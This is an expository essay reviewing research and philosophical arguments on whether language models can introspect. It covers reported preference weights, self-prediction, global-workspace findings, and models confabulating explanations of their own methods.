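The best evidence that models can do better comes from training them to have preferences that nobody could guess from the question alone. According to Lindsey, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights. In a made-up example, a model choosing a home might give price a weight of 0.8 and a balcony a weight of 0.3. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices, and further training on such reports made them more accurate. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices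 called themselves risk-seeking.

However, the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves, just as a person can know that they are careful with money without observing themselves decide anything. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, according to Singh and colleagues. A weight is also much simpler to report than a method. Someone can know that price counts for more than a balcony without knowing how the network combines the two.

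Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model on records of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. But Song and colleagues argue that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond the effect of similarity. A model may also predict what it would say by running the same computation, much as a person can find out how they would finish a sentence by starting it.

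In other studies, an outside predictor did at least as well as the models. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used their internal activity to measure how strongly they favored each answer. The models then predicted which of three levels that strength fell into, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the input vectors for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% to 57% of the time. The models' success therefore didn't require looking at their own activity.

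Newer models may be better at describing their decisions. The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues cites work by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 could describe how much different factors had counted in its decisions about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not. Matching people is not a very demanding standard, as the study of shoppers choosing stockings showed. The result also depends a lot on the task, since GPT-4o could report the weights that Plunkett and colleagues had trained into it.

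### Why a philosopher might not call it introspection

The post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that we should expect little introspection in models. In their first phase of training, they learn to predict text that others wrote, and a good model of people is more useful for this than a good model of oneself. Later training rewards helpful and correct answers, which may encourage a model to judge how certain it is. Following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, the post suggests that this doesn't require introspection, because a model can judge that a line of reasoning looks weak in the same way whether it or a user wrote it.

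The author also warns against generalizing from one kind of self-report to others. A model trained to count how often researchers had duplicated its internal activity from one token to the next would probably become excellent at this, but there is no reason to expect it to become good at any other kind of self-report. Each attention head extracts particular information, so a model may have many narrow abilities and no general ability to introspect. Lindsey looked for simple explanations of his own results and considers a set of separate, narrow circuits the most prosaic one. His different experiments worked best at different layers, which also suggests separate mechanisms.

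Nearly every "I" in a model's training data refers to someone else, so even a model with access to its own states might not connect them with the "I" in its replies. If a model were continuing a Reddit thread and a commenter in it reported an injected thought, we would probably call this a quirk. Macar, Yang and colleagues found that when they removed or swapped the user and assistant roles, Gemma detected injections less often but still raised no false alarms. When they presented the exchange as a story or a dialogue between named characters, it reported injections that hadn't happened. Its reports therefore remained linked to its states under some changes of speaker but not others.

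These arguments show that training was unlikely to produce introspection, but they can't rule out that models have it. Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for noticing anomalies could have developed for some other purpose, and Macar, Yang and colleagues found a circuit that detects them. The warning about generalizing is better supported, since nobody has found a model that can answer arbitrary questions about its own processing.

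### What the workspace findings leave unshown

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, distinguish two easily confused abilities in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is global availability, which means that information can be used for many purposes, including report. The other is self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself, such as how likely it is to succeed or whether it has just made an error.

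They think Gurnee and colleagues' experiments clearly show global availability in Claude. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and ask for tests of whether the workspace represents the model's confidence, its errors, and the boundary between what it knows and doesn't know. Gurnee and colleagues have since reported that "damn" and other words for failure appear in the workspace after the model is told not to think about a concept and fails. This may be a sign of self-monitoring, but these words could also reflect what any reader would expect from the text so far. The evidence would be stronger if the signal predicted errors that can't be seen in the text, and if removing it stopped the model from correcting them.

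The same commentary compares Claude's false account of how it adds with people's misreports of their own choices. Dehaene and Naccache write that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly only on slow computations that proceed one step at a time. If models are similar, they should report more accurately on a long calculation whose intermediate results pass through the workspace than on a sum they compute through two fast parallel paths.

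### Confabulation alongside monitoring

Models can monitor their knowledge and still confabulate about their methods, because these tasks require different information. A model can decide whether to answer a question about Michael Jordan using little more than a signal that the name is familiar. Describing how it added 36 and 59 would require reporting two computational paths and how they combined. The monitoring circuits that researchers have traced supply simpler signals, that a name is familiar or that something is unusual.

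A model can give an accurate report about itself and make something up in the same reply. Qwen was often right that something had happened to it but wrongly identified it as an apple. Opus 4.1 used a real trace of its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread", then invented a reason for saying it. So Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 isn't evidence against its ability to recognize Michael Batkin as an unfamiliar name, and that ability doesn't make the claim more credible.

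However, a model that reliably monitored its knowledge of its own methods would detect that it had none to report, and would say so. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it didn't know Batkin's sport, but not that it didn't know how it did arithmetic. Perhaps carrying the 1 is so familiar that the model treats it as something it knows, as it does with Karpathy's name.
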